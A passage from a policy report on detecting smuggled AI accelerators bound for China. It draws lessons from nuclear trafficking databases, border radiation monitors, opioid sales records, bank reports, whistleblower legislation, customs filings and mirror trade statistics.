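A register is most likely to fail at the second or third sale. The first buyer has a contract with Nvidia or a server builder and wants to buy again. A small reseller in another country may have no such contract or wish to buy again, and might not know the register exists. US law still applies to that sale, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that tracking chips once a foreign company owns them may be impractical without agreements between governments, because investigators need the company's records and sometimes access to its premises.

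Sales records are a poor substitute because they show who bought the chips, not where the chips are. Nvidia reported more than $23 billion in revenue from customers billed in Singapore for the year to January 2025, 18% of its total, but said the products almost always went elsewhere. It has since switched to reporting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, and the Senate letter asks it to explain the change.

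One remedy is to hold a company that resells servers responsible for them until the buyer confirms the transfer, which would give the company a reason to check that the buyer is real. Many countries do this with cars, sending fines to the previous owner until the buyer's name is on the record. Nvidia could add an incentive by limiting warranty repairs and software support to registered owners, though a customer in China who has paid a smuggler's premium may be willing to do without them. Neither measure would work against a front company, which can ignore the fines and dissolve itself.

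Local governments could close more of the gap. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship", according to Fortune (2025). That July, Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips leaving or passing through the country. A sale between two Malaysian companies does not cross a border, so it needs no such permit, even if the buyer plans to export the chips. A local registry could record that sale, if Malaysia were willing to make companies report it.

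## Reporting losses and seizures: nuclear trafficking records and border detectors

A register can show that a chip is missing, but finding it usually depends on a customs officer, a dealer in another country or someone else recognising it and reporting it to the right people. Governments have shared such reports about radioactive material for thirty years, and many have also put detectors at their borders.

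### The Incident and Trafficking Database

The IAEA set up its Incident and Trafficking Database in 1995, after a series of thefts from nuclear sites in the former Soviet Union. Only governments report to it. Each of the 145 participating states names an official contact, who sends the agency a form when radioactive material has gone missing, turned up unexpectedly or changed hands illegally. The database, as described in the agency's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*, covers failed attempts as well as successful ones, incidents inside one country as well as across borders, and scams in which a seller passes off a harmless substance as nuclear.

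The agency sorts the incidents into three groups by their connection with crime. Nuclear Engineering International gives the totals from 1993 to the end of 2025:

| Group | What it covers | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Confirmed or likely trafficking, malicious use or fraud | 359 | 8% |
| II | Too little information to judge intent | 1,120 | 24% |
| III | Trafficking and malicious use unlikely or ruled out | 3,147 | 68% |
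| All | | 4,626 | 100% |

A typical Group III case is an old hospital radiation source in a scrapyard, or a load of steel made from contaminated scrap. Thefts and attempted thefts account for 730 of the incidents, and almost 55% of those 730 happened during authorised transport. In most of the transport cases, the owner never recovered the material.

In 2025, 34 states reported 236 incidents to the IAEA. The 2024 total was 147, of which the IAEA (2025) classed three as probable trafficking or malicious use and 21 as undetermined. States were catching up on older incidents in 2025, according to *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (Nuclear News, 2026), so the rise does not mean that 2025 was a worse year.

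### Why the totals cannot measure the trade

Reporting is voluntary, and 111 of the 145 states reported nothing in 2025. Many of them probably had nothing to report, but outsiders can't tell which ones. The totals also depend on how hard each country looks. According to IAEA (2019), reports of discarded and contaminated material rose between 2003 and 2005, as countries installed radiation monitors at borders and scrapyards. A spike in 2006 occurred because one country changed its reporting practice.

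The totals also depend on how cases are classified. An early IAEA summary listed 16 confirmed cases of trafficking in plutonium or highly enriched uranium between 1993 and 2005. The 2019 fact sheet listed only 14 in its trafficking group for 1993 to 2018, excluding plutonium in instruments and smoke detectors. The agency had since regrouped its records and had probably moved some cases with unclear motives into Group II.

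The database mainly records smugglers' failures. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that the number of successful sales is unknown. The IAEA describes most known traffickers as amateurs or opportunists, but competent ones are less likely to appear in the records.

Reports of losses should fill part of this gap, but in most of the known seizures of weapons-usable material, no plant had reported anything missing. A 1992 theft shows how that can happen. Leonid Smirnov, who worked at the Luch plant near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in many portions, each small enough to pass as an ordinary processing loss, so the plant noticed nothing. Police found the uranium only because they stopped him at a railway station with acquaintances who had stolen batteries.

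### Uranium in Georgia and Moldova

Georgia, which lies between Russia and Armenia, has made several of the best-documented seizures. In June 2003 border guards at Sadakhlo, on the Armenian frontier, caught a man with 170 grams of highly enriched uranium. It was the only case involving weapons-grade material that Nuclear Engineering International reported for 2003 and 2004. In 2006 Oleg Khintsagov, a small trader from southern Russia, carried about 80 grams of highly enriched uranium to Tbilisi in his jacket to sell for $1 million. The buyer was a Georgian undercover agent. Khintsagov said he had two or three kilograms more at home, but investigators never found it.

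In 2010 two Armenians took 18 grams of highly enriched uranium to Tbilisi by train, hidden in a lead-lined cigarette packet, and also sold it to an undercover agent. They had obtained it through the man arrested in 2003. In 2011 police in Moldova posed as buyers and seized 4.4 grams in the capital, Chisinau. The gang had offered to supply kilograms. Its alleged leader escaped.

| Place and date | Highly enriched uranium | How the authorities found it |
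|---|---|---|
| Prague, December 1994 | 2.7 kg | Anonymous tip |
| Rousse, Bulgaria, May 1999 | 4 g | Customs officers suspected a driver |
| Sadakhlo, Georgia, June 2003 | 170 g | Border guards with radiation detectors |
| Tbilisi, February 2006 | 80 g | Undercover agent |
| Tbilisi, March 2010 | 18 g | Undercover agent |
| Chisinau, June 2011 | 4.4 g | Undercover police |

These seizures total about 3 kg, around a tenth of what the IAEA thinks a state would need for one bomb. Governments worried mainly because the small seizures looked like samples. The IAEA noted signs in some cases that the material came from larger unsecured stocks, but someone selling a few grams has an incentive to exaggerate the supply, and police who buy the sample rarely reach the supplier.

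### How border monitors work

The most common radiation monitor is a pair of pillars with a traffic lane between them. Plastic panels inside the pillars flash when gamma rays hit them, and tubes of helium-3 gas detect neutrons. A lorry drives through slowly while a computer compares the radiation count with the normal background. If the count is too high, an officer sends the lorry aside and uses a handheld device to identify the source.

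Choosing the alarm threshold is difficult. Suppose a panel normally counts 2,000 gamma rays in the time a lorry takes to pass. Chance alone will move that count up or down by about 45, the square root of 2,000. An alarm set at about 2,225, five times that variation above normal, would almost never go off by chance. But cat litter, ceramic tiles, bananas and potash fertiliser are all slightly radioactive and can push the count above the threshold. A higher threshold would let such cargo through, along with the weaker sources that the monitors are supposed to catch.

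Highly enriched uranium is one of those weaker sources. Three millimetres of lead stop about 98% of its main gamma rays, and it gives off few neutrons. Plutonium is easier to detect because its neutrons pass through lead.

The United States paid for many of the monitors abroad. The Energy Department's Second Line of Defense programme began equipping foreign border crossings in 1998, starting in Russia, and its Megaports Initiative extended the work to seaports in 2003. At home, American customs had screened about 680 million vehicles and containers by 2012. These set off 2.8 million alarms, about one for every 240 screened, and officials have never announced that any came from smuggled weapons material.

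### What the monitors achieved

Detectors led to one of the six seizures in the table, while informants and undercover police accounted for four. Detectors have been much better at finding lost medical and industrial radioactive sources, which has probably prevented injuries. They may also deter some smugglers or force them to shield their goods, but nobody has measured either effect, and the lead-lined packet of 2010 still got across the border.

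Auditors found that the people around the monitors were often the weak point. In December 2005 GAO investigators drove through two American land crossings with enough radioactive material for two dirty bombs. The monitors at both crossings sounded an alarm, but the investigators showed forged Nuclear Regulatory Commission licences, and the officers, who had no quick way to check them, let the cars in. Customs later arranged for officers to confirm licences with the commission. A 2006 GAO report on monitors abroad described corrupt border officials, poor maintenance and some equipment that could not detect neutrons.

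The detector programs also had money problems. By 2012 the Megaports Initiative had spent about $850 million and finished 42 of its 100 planned ports, and the government then cut its budget sharply. The Department of Homeland Security also tried to replace its monitors in the United States with ones that could distinguish uranium from harmless radioactive goods such as cat litter. GAO found that the new machines were only marginally better at detecting lightly shielded uranium and cost more than twice as much, and the department abandoned them in 2011.

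Accelerators emit no radiation for a border monitor to detect, but the lesson of the December 2005 test applies to any method of flagging suspicious cargo. An officer who stops a crate of servers at Port Klang needs to be able to check with the manufacturer or BIS, within minutes, whether the serial numbers match the paperwork.

### Nuclear forensics

When police seize uranium, laboratories can often work out where it came from. Scientists first measure the proportions of its isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. The share of uranium-235 shows how enriched the material is. Any uranium-236 shows that it has been in a reactor, since natural uranium contains almost none. Chemical impurities and the shape of the grains give clues to the factory process, and the container may carry fingerprints or dust.

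The material also contains a clock. Uranium-234, which is always present, decays into thorium-230 with a half-life of about 245,500 years, and purification removes the thorium. For young material, the time since the last purification follows from a simple ratio:

thorium-230 atoms ÷ uranium-234 atoms ≈ 0.693 × age ÷ 245,500

After 20 years there are about 56 thorium atoms for every million of uranium-234, which a good laboratory can measure.

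These methods work best for linking one seizure to another. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* reports that the composition of two small samples found in the Czech Republic in 1995 matched them to the uranium seized in Prague the year before. Analysts also found that samples from Rousse in 1999, Paris in 2001 and Chisinau in 2011 were nearly identical, and most suspect that all three came from Mayak, a Russian nuclear complex in the Urals. Someone may have been selling from one stolen stock for more than a decade.

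A laboratory needs samples or records from a factory to identify it with confidence as the source, and states guard these closely. Russian scientists agreed that Khintsagov's uranium was highly enriched but said their sample was too small to show its origin. Even a certain match to Mayak would not show who took the material out, when, or how many people had held it since.

A manufacturer can trace an accelerator to its first buyer from its serial number, as Gigabyte did with the rack in Shanghai. But a serial number, like an isotope ratio, shows only where the item started, and investigators still have to follow invoices from there. They would learn more by comparing chips found in different places. If chips in three Chinese laboratories all came from one Malaysian reseller's orders, that reseller would be the obvious one to investigate first.

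### ARCOS: good data that officials barely used

During the opioid epidemic, the United States already had detailed sales records for another diverted product, prescription opioids. Since the 1970s, manufacturers and distributors have had to report their sales of the most tightly controlled narcotics to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The DEA's database, the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS), records the seller, buyer, drug, quantity and date of each sale.

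Between 2006 and 2012, ARCOS recorded the sale of 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills. Distributors sent nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years to a single pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, which had 392 inhabitants, or about 23,000 pills per resident. A simple query for pills per resident would have put Kermit near the top of a national list. The public learned the full figures only in 2019, after newspapers sued for the data. That year the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the DEA was slow to respond to the epidemic and made poor use of its own data.

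The DEA used ARCOS mostly to support cases that agents had already opened. Distributors also had to report suspicious orders, meaning those of unusual size, frequency or pattern. Yet in 2017 only eight of about 1,400 registered companies were sending these reports to the DEA's central database. Others reported to local offices or not at all. Distributors also could not see their competitors' sales, so a pharmacy could split its orders among several of them without looking unusual to any. In 2018 the DEA began telling distributors how many others had supplied the same customer.

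The agency was not solely to blame. Doctors had written prescriptions for many of the pills, distributors earned money on every order, and Congress in 2016 made it harder for the DEA to immediately suspend a company's shipments. But ARCOS shows that a complete record does not guarantee enforcement. A chip register would need someone required to examine each large mismatch by a fixed date, and an auditor to check that they did. Resellers would also benefit from knowing whether a customer had just placed the same order elsewhere, since the group behind the false Thai end users allegedly tried again after its first order failed.

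### What companies must report about missing chips

A company that loses a large radioactive source in the United States must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission immediately, but no general US rule requires a company to tell BIS when an accelerator is lost or stolen. Some licences carry reporting conditions, and an exporter who learns that an export filing was wrong must correct it. A loss should also show up eventually in the twice-yearly inventories that a few data-centre operators send to BIS.

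Otherwise BIS relies on voluntary disclosure. A company that reports its own violation can expect a lower penalty, but a distributor that only suspects a customer of smuggling has no violation of its own to disclose. The rules also forbid companies to service or finance goods they know were exported illegally, which is sensible but gives them another reason to avoid finding out. The Chip Security Act, a bill mainly about confirming chips' locations, would add a duty to notify BIS of suspected diversion.

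### A shared record of incidents

A database of accelerator incidents could borrow much of the IAEA's design, including national contacts and its sorting of incidents into three groups by intent, but it would need three changes. Companies as well as governments should report, because Nvidia, server builders and freight firms usually learn of a problem first. Reporting should be compulsory and due within days. Every entry should list serial numbers, so that accelerators found later anywhere in the world can be matched to it.

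The Taiwanese case would have been a useful first entry in the database. The 74 servers that reached China hold 592 accelerators if each has the usual eight, and the builder should have their serial numbers. A repair shop in Singapore or a buyer of second-hand servers in Dubai could check a published list before handling one. The database's operators would also need to treat reports of theft with some suspicion, because a reseller that had sold its servers to China could claim they were stolen. Asking for a police report and the insurer's findings would make such a lie riskier.

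Cooperation would be harder for accelerators than it is for uranium. China and Russia take part in the IAEA's database because no government wants unknown people to have bomb material. Holding a smuggled accelerator is legal in China, so Chinese police would have no reason to report one. Entries from inside China would have to come from journalists, researchers such as C4ADS, and informants.

### Bank reports of suspicious payments

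A bank in the United States that suspects illegal activity involving $5,000 or more must generally file a suspicious activity report within 30 days with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. In November 2023 FinCEN and BIS gave banks a code for marking reports about the evasion of export controls anywhere in the world. They had earlier created a code for evasion involving goods going to Russia, and FinCEN identified 333 reports of that kind in about a year, covering nearly $1 billion.

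Banks could have noticed warning signs in payments in the chip cases. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* advises banks to look for payers that do not match the listed end user, and for new companies that start moving large sums soon after a rule changes. ALX Solutions, a California company, fits both descriptions. Its founders allegedly set it up 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips it later sold, and it received about $1 million from a company in China that its shipping papers did not name. Janford, the Tampa front company, allegedly received nearly $4 million from China.

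But banks usually see only the payment, not the export papers, unless they are financing the shipment. A wire from China to an electronics firm in California is normal. BIS can read the export filing, which names the recipient but not the payer. Comparing FinCEN's reports with export filings would link payers to recipients. A careful smuggler could still route the money through the false end user in Malaysia, so that the payer and recipient matched.

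It is hard to know how much banks have already contributed, because the law forbids them to reveal that they have filed a report and prosecutors don't mention such reports in indictments. FinCEN also received about 4.6 million reports of all kinds in 2023, which raises doubt, as with ARCOS, about whether anybody reads the relevant ones.

### The Stop Stealing our Chips Act

Paying for tips about smuggled chips is an obvious step, since tips have found more smuggled uranium than detectors have. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would have the Commerce Department set up a reward programme within 120 days. Informants whose original information led to a fine would receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. Foreigners would qualify, which matters because warehouse clerks in Johor or Bangkok may know more about smuggling than officials in Washington. Informants could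 report anonymously through a lawyer, but the department could ask for their names before paying.

The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation. It would then have to update the informant at least every 90 days. An employer that punished an informant could have to reinstate them with double back pay. In practice, this protection would help few people abroad, because they would have to sue in an American court.

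Informants are rewarded only if someone pays a fine. If BIS had collected in full the $95 million administrative penalty it imposed on a design-software company in 2025, an informant could have earned $9.5 million to $28.5 million. A front company such as Janford may have no assets left by the time investigators reach it. The programme's stated purpose also covers tips that lead to the forfeiture of property, but under the bill awards come only from fines, so a tip that led agents to seize a warehouse of servers might earn nothing. Congress could fix this by paying informants a share of the value of seized goods.

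Compliance officers and internal auditors, who are well placed to notice diversion, would generally have to report inside their company first and wait 120 days. They could go to the government sooner if they reasonably believed the company was obstructing an investigation or the conduct was likely to cause significant financial harm. Shipments can reach China within a week, so 120 days is a long delay, but without it staff might bypass the controls that stopped the Thai order.

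A whistleblower law firm, which would profit from the bill, argues in *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) that FinCEN's existing reward programme does not clearly cover violations of the export rules. It also lists the main objections, including false tips and the extra work for BIS, which is a serious problem for an agency with a small budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission, whose programme was the model for the one in the bill, received about 24,000 tips in 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. The bill would let the department bar people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible.

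The Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a whistleblower bill, without objection on 20 May 2026. The House received it the next day and held it "at the desk" instead of sending it to a committee (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). A House committee had approved the House's own version by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April (FastDemocracy, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). In July, members of Congress moved to add three other export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), but apparently not this one. The House does not seem to have acted on it by early December. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

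## What customs services see, and what trade statistics reveal

A smuggled server normally passes through customs at least once on its way to China, usually with a declaration, which may be false. This gives officers a chance to stop it, and in the Taiwanese case they stopped 56 of the servers. The declarations also go into national trade statistics, which economists have long used to look for undetected smuggling.

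### The export filing

One of Hao Global's purchases shows how little customs may notice. According to The Wire China, the Houston company bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo in October 2024 for $10.8 million. A baseboard connects up to eight accelerators, so full boards would have cost $22,500 a chip. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was American, but his buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November a courier took the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina to New York, then flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

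A shipment like this needs an export filing with the US government. The International Trade Administration's *Electronic Export Information (EEI)* gives the threshold as $2,500 per tariff number, which a single H100 far exceeds, and goods that need a licence require a filing at any value. The filing lists the exporter, recipient, destination, tariff code, weight and value, and for air freight it is due two hours before departure.

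The Federal Register's *Foreign Trade Regulations* (2008) exempts the filings from public disclosure unless the Commerce Secretary decides that secrecy would harm the national interest. Lenovo therefore had no easy way to learn that boards it had sold for use in the United States were leaving the country. BIS could have matched the sale to the filing only if it had Lenovo's sales records.

### The tariff code

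Customs services classify goods with the Harmonized System, an international list of more than 5,000 product categories, each with a six-digit code. A server with eight H100s usually falls under 8471.50, "processing units", along with the cheap servers that run company websites. Accelerator cards shipped separately are often classified as computer parts, in the same category as cases and circuit boards.

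Export controls on chips depend on speed, which the tariff code does not record. A Justice Department court filing gives the original threshold as a total processing performance of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips that also perform well enough for their size. American export filings have a separate field for the export control classification, but the exporter fills it in, and a smuggler can enter the number for an ordinary computer. Import declarations in most countries have no such field.

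Weight and value are more revealing. An ordinary server might cost $10,000 and weigh 30 kilograms, or a little over $300 a kilogram, while an eight-H100 server costs about $2,300 a kilogram. A computer could flag every shipment of "processing units" above $1,000 a kilogram. Smugglers could understate the value, but the declaration would then not match the invoice and the bank transfer.

Some smugglers also change the goods in transit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* describes companies removing accelerators from servers after an inspection. The accelerators could then be shipped onward as computer parts.

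### Risk scores and opened crates

Customs officers can't open every shipment, so they use software to choose which ones to inspect. One reason the Federal Register (2005) gave for electronic filing is that it helps officials pick out suspicious shipments before export. Typical warning signs are a new exporter, a freight agent named as the final recipient, or an address that also belongs to a company on the Entity List.

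Even a good scoring rule produces many false alarms when smuggling is rare. Suppose exporters send 10,000 server shipments in a month and 20 of them are diversions. A rule that flags 80% of the diversions and 2% of the honest shipments would flag 16 diversions and about 200 honest shipments. Officers would have to open 13 or 14 shipments for each diversion they found, and they would also have to recognise what was inside.

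Customs services physically inspect about 2% of the world's shipping containers. Accelerators mostly travel by air, and staff who X-ray air cargo for explosives have no reason to stop a server.

Exports also get less attention than imports. The IMF (2019) lists four broad tasks for customs services: collecting duties and taxes, applying trade policy, compiling statistics, and stopping dangerous or illicit goods. Nearly all the revenue comes from imports, and a dangerous import usually puts the importing country's own citizens at risk. According to GAO's *Trade Enforcement*, US Customs and Border Protection works at more than 300 ports and has not met the staffing levels Congress set for trade positions.

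The *Audit of CBP Export Control Activities* explained in 2007 that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) mostly enforces other departments' export rules. After a later audit of land crossings, CBP promised to create a dedicated office for outbound enforcement, with its own budget and performance measures, by April 2024 (HSToday). A country such as Malaysia has even less reason to search exports for violations of American law.

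Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of export documents as having low effectiveness. They think language models could make these checks cheaper by doing much of the reviewing, but the models would still rely on documents that smugglers can forge. Avellar and Grunewald expect the method to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

### Free-trade zones and transshipment

Customs services see the least of goods in transit. Under Commerce Department guidance archived in 2013, goods shipped through the United States from one foreign country to another needed no export filing if they never entered the American market. Many transit hubs have similar exemptions, as well as free-trade zones where companies can store, repack and relabel goods before paying duty. A shipment can enter a zone as Nvidia servers and leave under another description, sometimes with a new seller on the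 invoice.

Harithas's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes that the US government require chips to be tagged at the point of sale and shipped through approved logistics firms. The firms would use digital waybills and tell BIS about any consignment that did not arrive on time. This might have stopped the Hao Global shipment, because a courier who knew that the boards were for an American customer should have asked why they were flying to Singapore. It would do little once an overseas reseller had taken delivery and hired another carrier.

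### Mirror statistics

Mirror statistics compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports of the same goods. Suppose Malaysia records $300 million of servers sent to Hong Kong in a year, and Hong Kong records $126 million arriving from Malaysia. Import values normally include freight and insurance, while export values leave them out. If those costs add 5%, the calculation is:

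gap = $300 million − ($126 million ÷ 1.05) = $180 million

At $300,000 per server, the value missing from Hong Kong's figure equals 600 servers. The servers may have gone elsewhere, or importers may have undervalued them or declared them as something else. If Hong Kong's figure were larger than Malaysia's, it would be more likely that exporters had hidden goods from Malaysian customs.

Comparing export and import records works best when a trader has a reason to lie in only one of them. Fisman (2009) points out in *Measuring Tariff Evasion and Smuggling* that shippers have to describe their cargo to both export and import officials. The figure from the record where lying brings no benefit can then serve as the benchmark.

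### Missing imports from Hong Kong

*Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei, 2003; final version 2004) compared Hong Kong's records of exports to mainland China with China's records of the same imports, covering 1,663 products in 1998. Hong Kong's exporters had little reason to lie, but Chinese importers paid tariffs and value-added tax that averaged 36%. For each product, the study took the logarithm of reported exports minus the logarithm of reported imports and tested whether this gap grew with the tax rate.

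Each extra percentage point of tax widened the gap by about 3%. If two products differed only in their tax rates, 20% and 40%, the study's main coefficient of 2.93 implies that the gap for the second would be 0.586 larger (0.20 × 2.93), and reported imports would be about 44% lower for the same reported exports. The effect was small at low tax rates and rose sharply above 34%.

Most of the evasion seems to have been mislabelling. The gap was larger when similar products had lower tax rates, which suggests that importers declared their goods as the lower-taxed products. Once the economists allowed for this, they found no evidence that importers under-reported total quantities. In 1996 the average gap for furniture was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed types than for the least taxed. The difference fell to about 3% after China made furniture tax rates uniform in 1997.

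The raw gaps were misleading because, on average, China recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded as its own exports. Chinese officials probably counted some goods that had only passed through the city. This error does not undermine the result, since there is no reason to expect it to grow with the tax rate.

Accelerator smugglers have less need to declare a false customs code, because controlled and ordinary servers share the same one. If a smuggler declares H100s as generic computer parts at their true value in both the exporting and importing countries, the two countries' records will match.

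### Smuggled antiques

In *The Smuggling of Art, and the Art of Smuggling*, Fisman and Wei (2009) studied a trade in which exporters, rather than importers, have a reason to lie to customs. Many countries forbid the export of antiques without a permit. The United States charges no tariff on antiques and generally admits them even if they were exported illegally, but it can seize items that importers declare falsely. Fisman and Wei therefore used American import records as the benchmark and compared them with the exports to the United States that 162 countries reported for 1996 to 2005.

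The gap was wider for countries rated more corrupt in surveys, with a correlation of 0.52 in the data for 2000. The estimates imply that smuggling from relatively corrupt countries such as Egypt or Mexico ran at more than twice the rate from Italy or Greece. Corruption mattered more in countries whose objects are among the Metropolitan Museum's 493 highlights from before the nineteenth century, where smugglers had more to take.

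Sloppy record-keeping could have produced the same pattern, so the economists repeated the test with toys, which also enter the United States tariff-free. Corruption made no difference to the gap for toys. The pattern for antiques also appeared in Canadian, German, British and Swiss import records.

Fisman and Wei declined to estimate total smuggling from their results. Reported imports usually exceed reported exports for all kinds of goods, and any total would depend on a guess about how much is smuggled out of the least corrupt countries. Their method does show where smuggling is relatively common, which helps a customs service decide where to look.

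Accelerators bound for China resemble antiques more than taxed furniture:

| Trade | Reason to lie on export | Reason to lie on import | Better record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxed goods, Hong Kong to China | Little | Avoiding tariffs and value-added tax | Hong Kong's exports |
| Antiques to the United States | Avoiding an export ban | Little, and false declarations risk seizure | US imports |
| Accelerators through South-East Asia to China | Avoiding permits and American law | Value-added tax, and Beijing's pressure on firms to buy Chinese chips | Probably China's imports |

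If Chinese import records separated accelerators from other computers, they might give a better count than the records of the countries the chips pass through.

### Innocent gaps

A large gap between two countries' trade records often has an ordinary explanation. The UN Statistics Division's *IMTS Bilateral asymmetries* (2019) uses trade between Canada and China as an example. In 2016 Canada recorded $48.6 billion of imports from China, $21.3 billion more than China recorded exporting to Canada. Of those imports, $20.6 billion had come through other places, including $16.7 billion through the United States, and China may have recorded much of this as exports to those places. Goods still at sea when the year ended accounted for only about $0.2 billion of the gap.

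Much of the mismatch between countries' trade statistics comes from recording rules, because importing countries record where goods were made and exporting countries record their last known destination. OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026) reports that the value of semiconductors the United States recorded sending to Mexico in 2024 differed by about $10.2 billion from the value Mexico recorded receiving from the United States. Many of the chips came from other countries, and Mexico attributed them to those countries. That gap is more than twice the $4.6 billion of processors that Bloomberg found Megaspeed had imported.

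Accelerators are especially likely to produce such gaps because factories in Taiwan make the chips and companies in Singapore resell many of them. Re-exports make up roughly 90% of Hong Kong's exports, and only about 30% of countries report the value and destination of their re-exports. Trade statistics leave out transshipped goods, so servers that only changed planes in Japan might not appear in Japanese figures.

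Changes over time are more informative than a single gap. *Detecting Anti-dumping Circumvention* (2022) treats countries as points in a network and looks for products that start to move through a third country after an importer imposes a punitive duty. The same search could start from October 2022, when the chip controls began. But Malaysia was building many real data centres at the same time, so a rise in its server imports is weak evidence of smuggling unless its exports to China rise too.

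### C4ADS's 50 shipments

Records of individual shipments avoid many of these problems, because they may include the model name, the seller and the buyer. Commercial firms sell such records from several countries, including India and Vietnam. C4ADS used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, or roughly the price of one eight-H100 server.

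In earlier work with the New York Times, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted chips. Trade records showed the same company sending similar hardware to Beijing. In *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), the open-source investigation group All Eyes on Wagner traced A100s from a Mumbai company to firms in Malaysia. The group also named a buyer in Chengdu that it could not find in company records.

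At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, $13.4 million would buy around 500 H100s, less than 0.1 per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents. The method mostly finds smugglers who carelessly name the chips in their paperwork. The shipments are better evidence of routes than of volume, and each gives investigators a company to question.

### Chips for Russia since 2022

Russia is the closest large test of export controls on chips. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Japan and Britain cut off exports of most advanced electronics. They later agreed on a shared list of high-priority goods, which by 2024 had 50 six-digit tariff codes in several tiers. The top tier covers the integrated circuits that Ukraine kept finding in Russian missiles and drones, and another includes 8471.50, the tariff code for servers.

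The list lets any customs officer check shipments by product code, without measuring a chip's speed. It works because the coalition wants to stop nearly everything in those categories from reaching Russia. China can lawfully buy ordinary servers, so applying the same codes there would flag a huge amount of legal trade. Each country may add its own digits to the six-digit international codes, so governments could use them to identify servers with accelerators. That would be quicker than waiting for the next international revision in 2028.

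Trade moved quickly to other routes. US officials calculated that Armenia imported 515% more chips and processors from the United States in 2022 than in 2021, and sent 97% of them on to Russia. Kazakhstan's chip exports to Russia rose from about $12,000 to $3.7 million over the same period. Most of the trade later went through mainland China and Hong Kong.

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so researchers rely on its partners' records. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) found that partners served by Russia's Pacific coast had increased their share of its recorded trade from 29% to 43%, while the western partners' share fell from 42% to 26%. Researchers can use these records to show that trade has moved east, but not to identify which port to monitor, because the records don't include Russian ports and only a third of the trade by value comes from partners that report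 how goods travelled.

The measured effect of export controls on Russia's supply depends on whether one counts value or volume. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of semiconductor technology rose from $1.8 billion in 2021 to $2.5 billion in 2022. It later found that imports of "battlefield goods" in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10% lower by value than before the controls. But the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies found that Chinese prices for controlled goods sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other customers. At an 87% higher price, the same money buys about 47% fewer goods. Some of the price increase may reflect a shift to better products, but the fall in volume was probably much larger than the fall in value.

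Oil was much easier to redirect than machinery. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) estimates that 90% to 95% of Russia's seaborne crude went to other buyers. It judges that only a minority of the barred trade in machinery and specialised inputs was redirected, but it has no direct estimate and assumes that between half and four-fifths was lost.

Pressure on banks and transit countries also seems to have helped. In December 2023 the US government threatened foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. US officials later said that shipments of high-priority goods from Hong Kong to Russia were 28% lower in the first five months of 2024 than a year earlier.

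Higher prices could matter more for accelerators than for the cheap chips used in missiles. Doubling the price of a $5 chip hardly affects a missile maker, while a 50% smuggling markup would add well over $100 million to the cost of a Chinese company's 10,000-accelerator cluster. But smuggling servers is worthwhile with far fewer shipments, so there are fewer chances to catch one.

### The BBC China

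In the early 2000s Libya was secretly buying uranium enrichment equipment from a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, made thousands of centrifuge parts, which it said it had believed were for the oil and gas industry, and shipped them to Dubai. Khan's associates then sent them on with papers that reportedly described them as used machine parts.

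American and British intelligence agencies had penetrated the network and knew which ship was carrying the parts. In October 2003 the German-owned freighter BBC China passed through the Suez Canal on its way to Libya. At the two governments' request, the owner diverted it to Taranto, Italy, where officials removed five containers. No routine inspection had stopped the parts in Malaysia or Dubai, and the paperwork gave officers little reason to stop them.

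Intelligence narrowed an otherwise impossible search to a short list of containers, but the list omitted another container of centrifuge parts, which stayed on the ship and reached Libya. Libya reported it in 2004, after giving up its weapons programme. Libya had begun secret talks with Britain and the United States months before the seizure, so the interception probably strengthened the British and American position rather than causing Libya to give up the programme by itself.

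A similar tip about accelerators would need to include a container or air waybill number and arrive within days, because servers can be flown from Singapore to Hong Kong in four hours, whereas a freighter takes more than a week to sail from Dubai to Libya. The country where the goods are located also needs a legal basis for holding them. The German owner of the BBC China cooperated, but a carrier with a smuggler's server on board may not.

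### Controls in the transit countries

Malaysia had no general law on exports of strategic goods when the centrifuge parts left. It passed the Strategic Trade Act in 2010 and used it for the July 2025 permit rule on American AI chips. The government also reminded companies that they must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping an unlisted item if they know or have reason to suspect that it will be misused.

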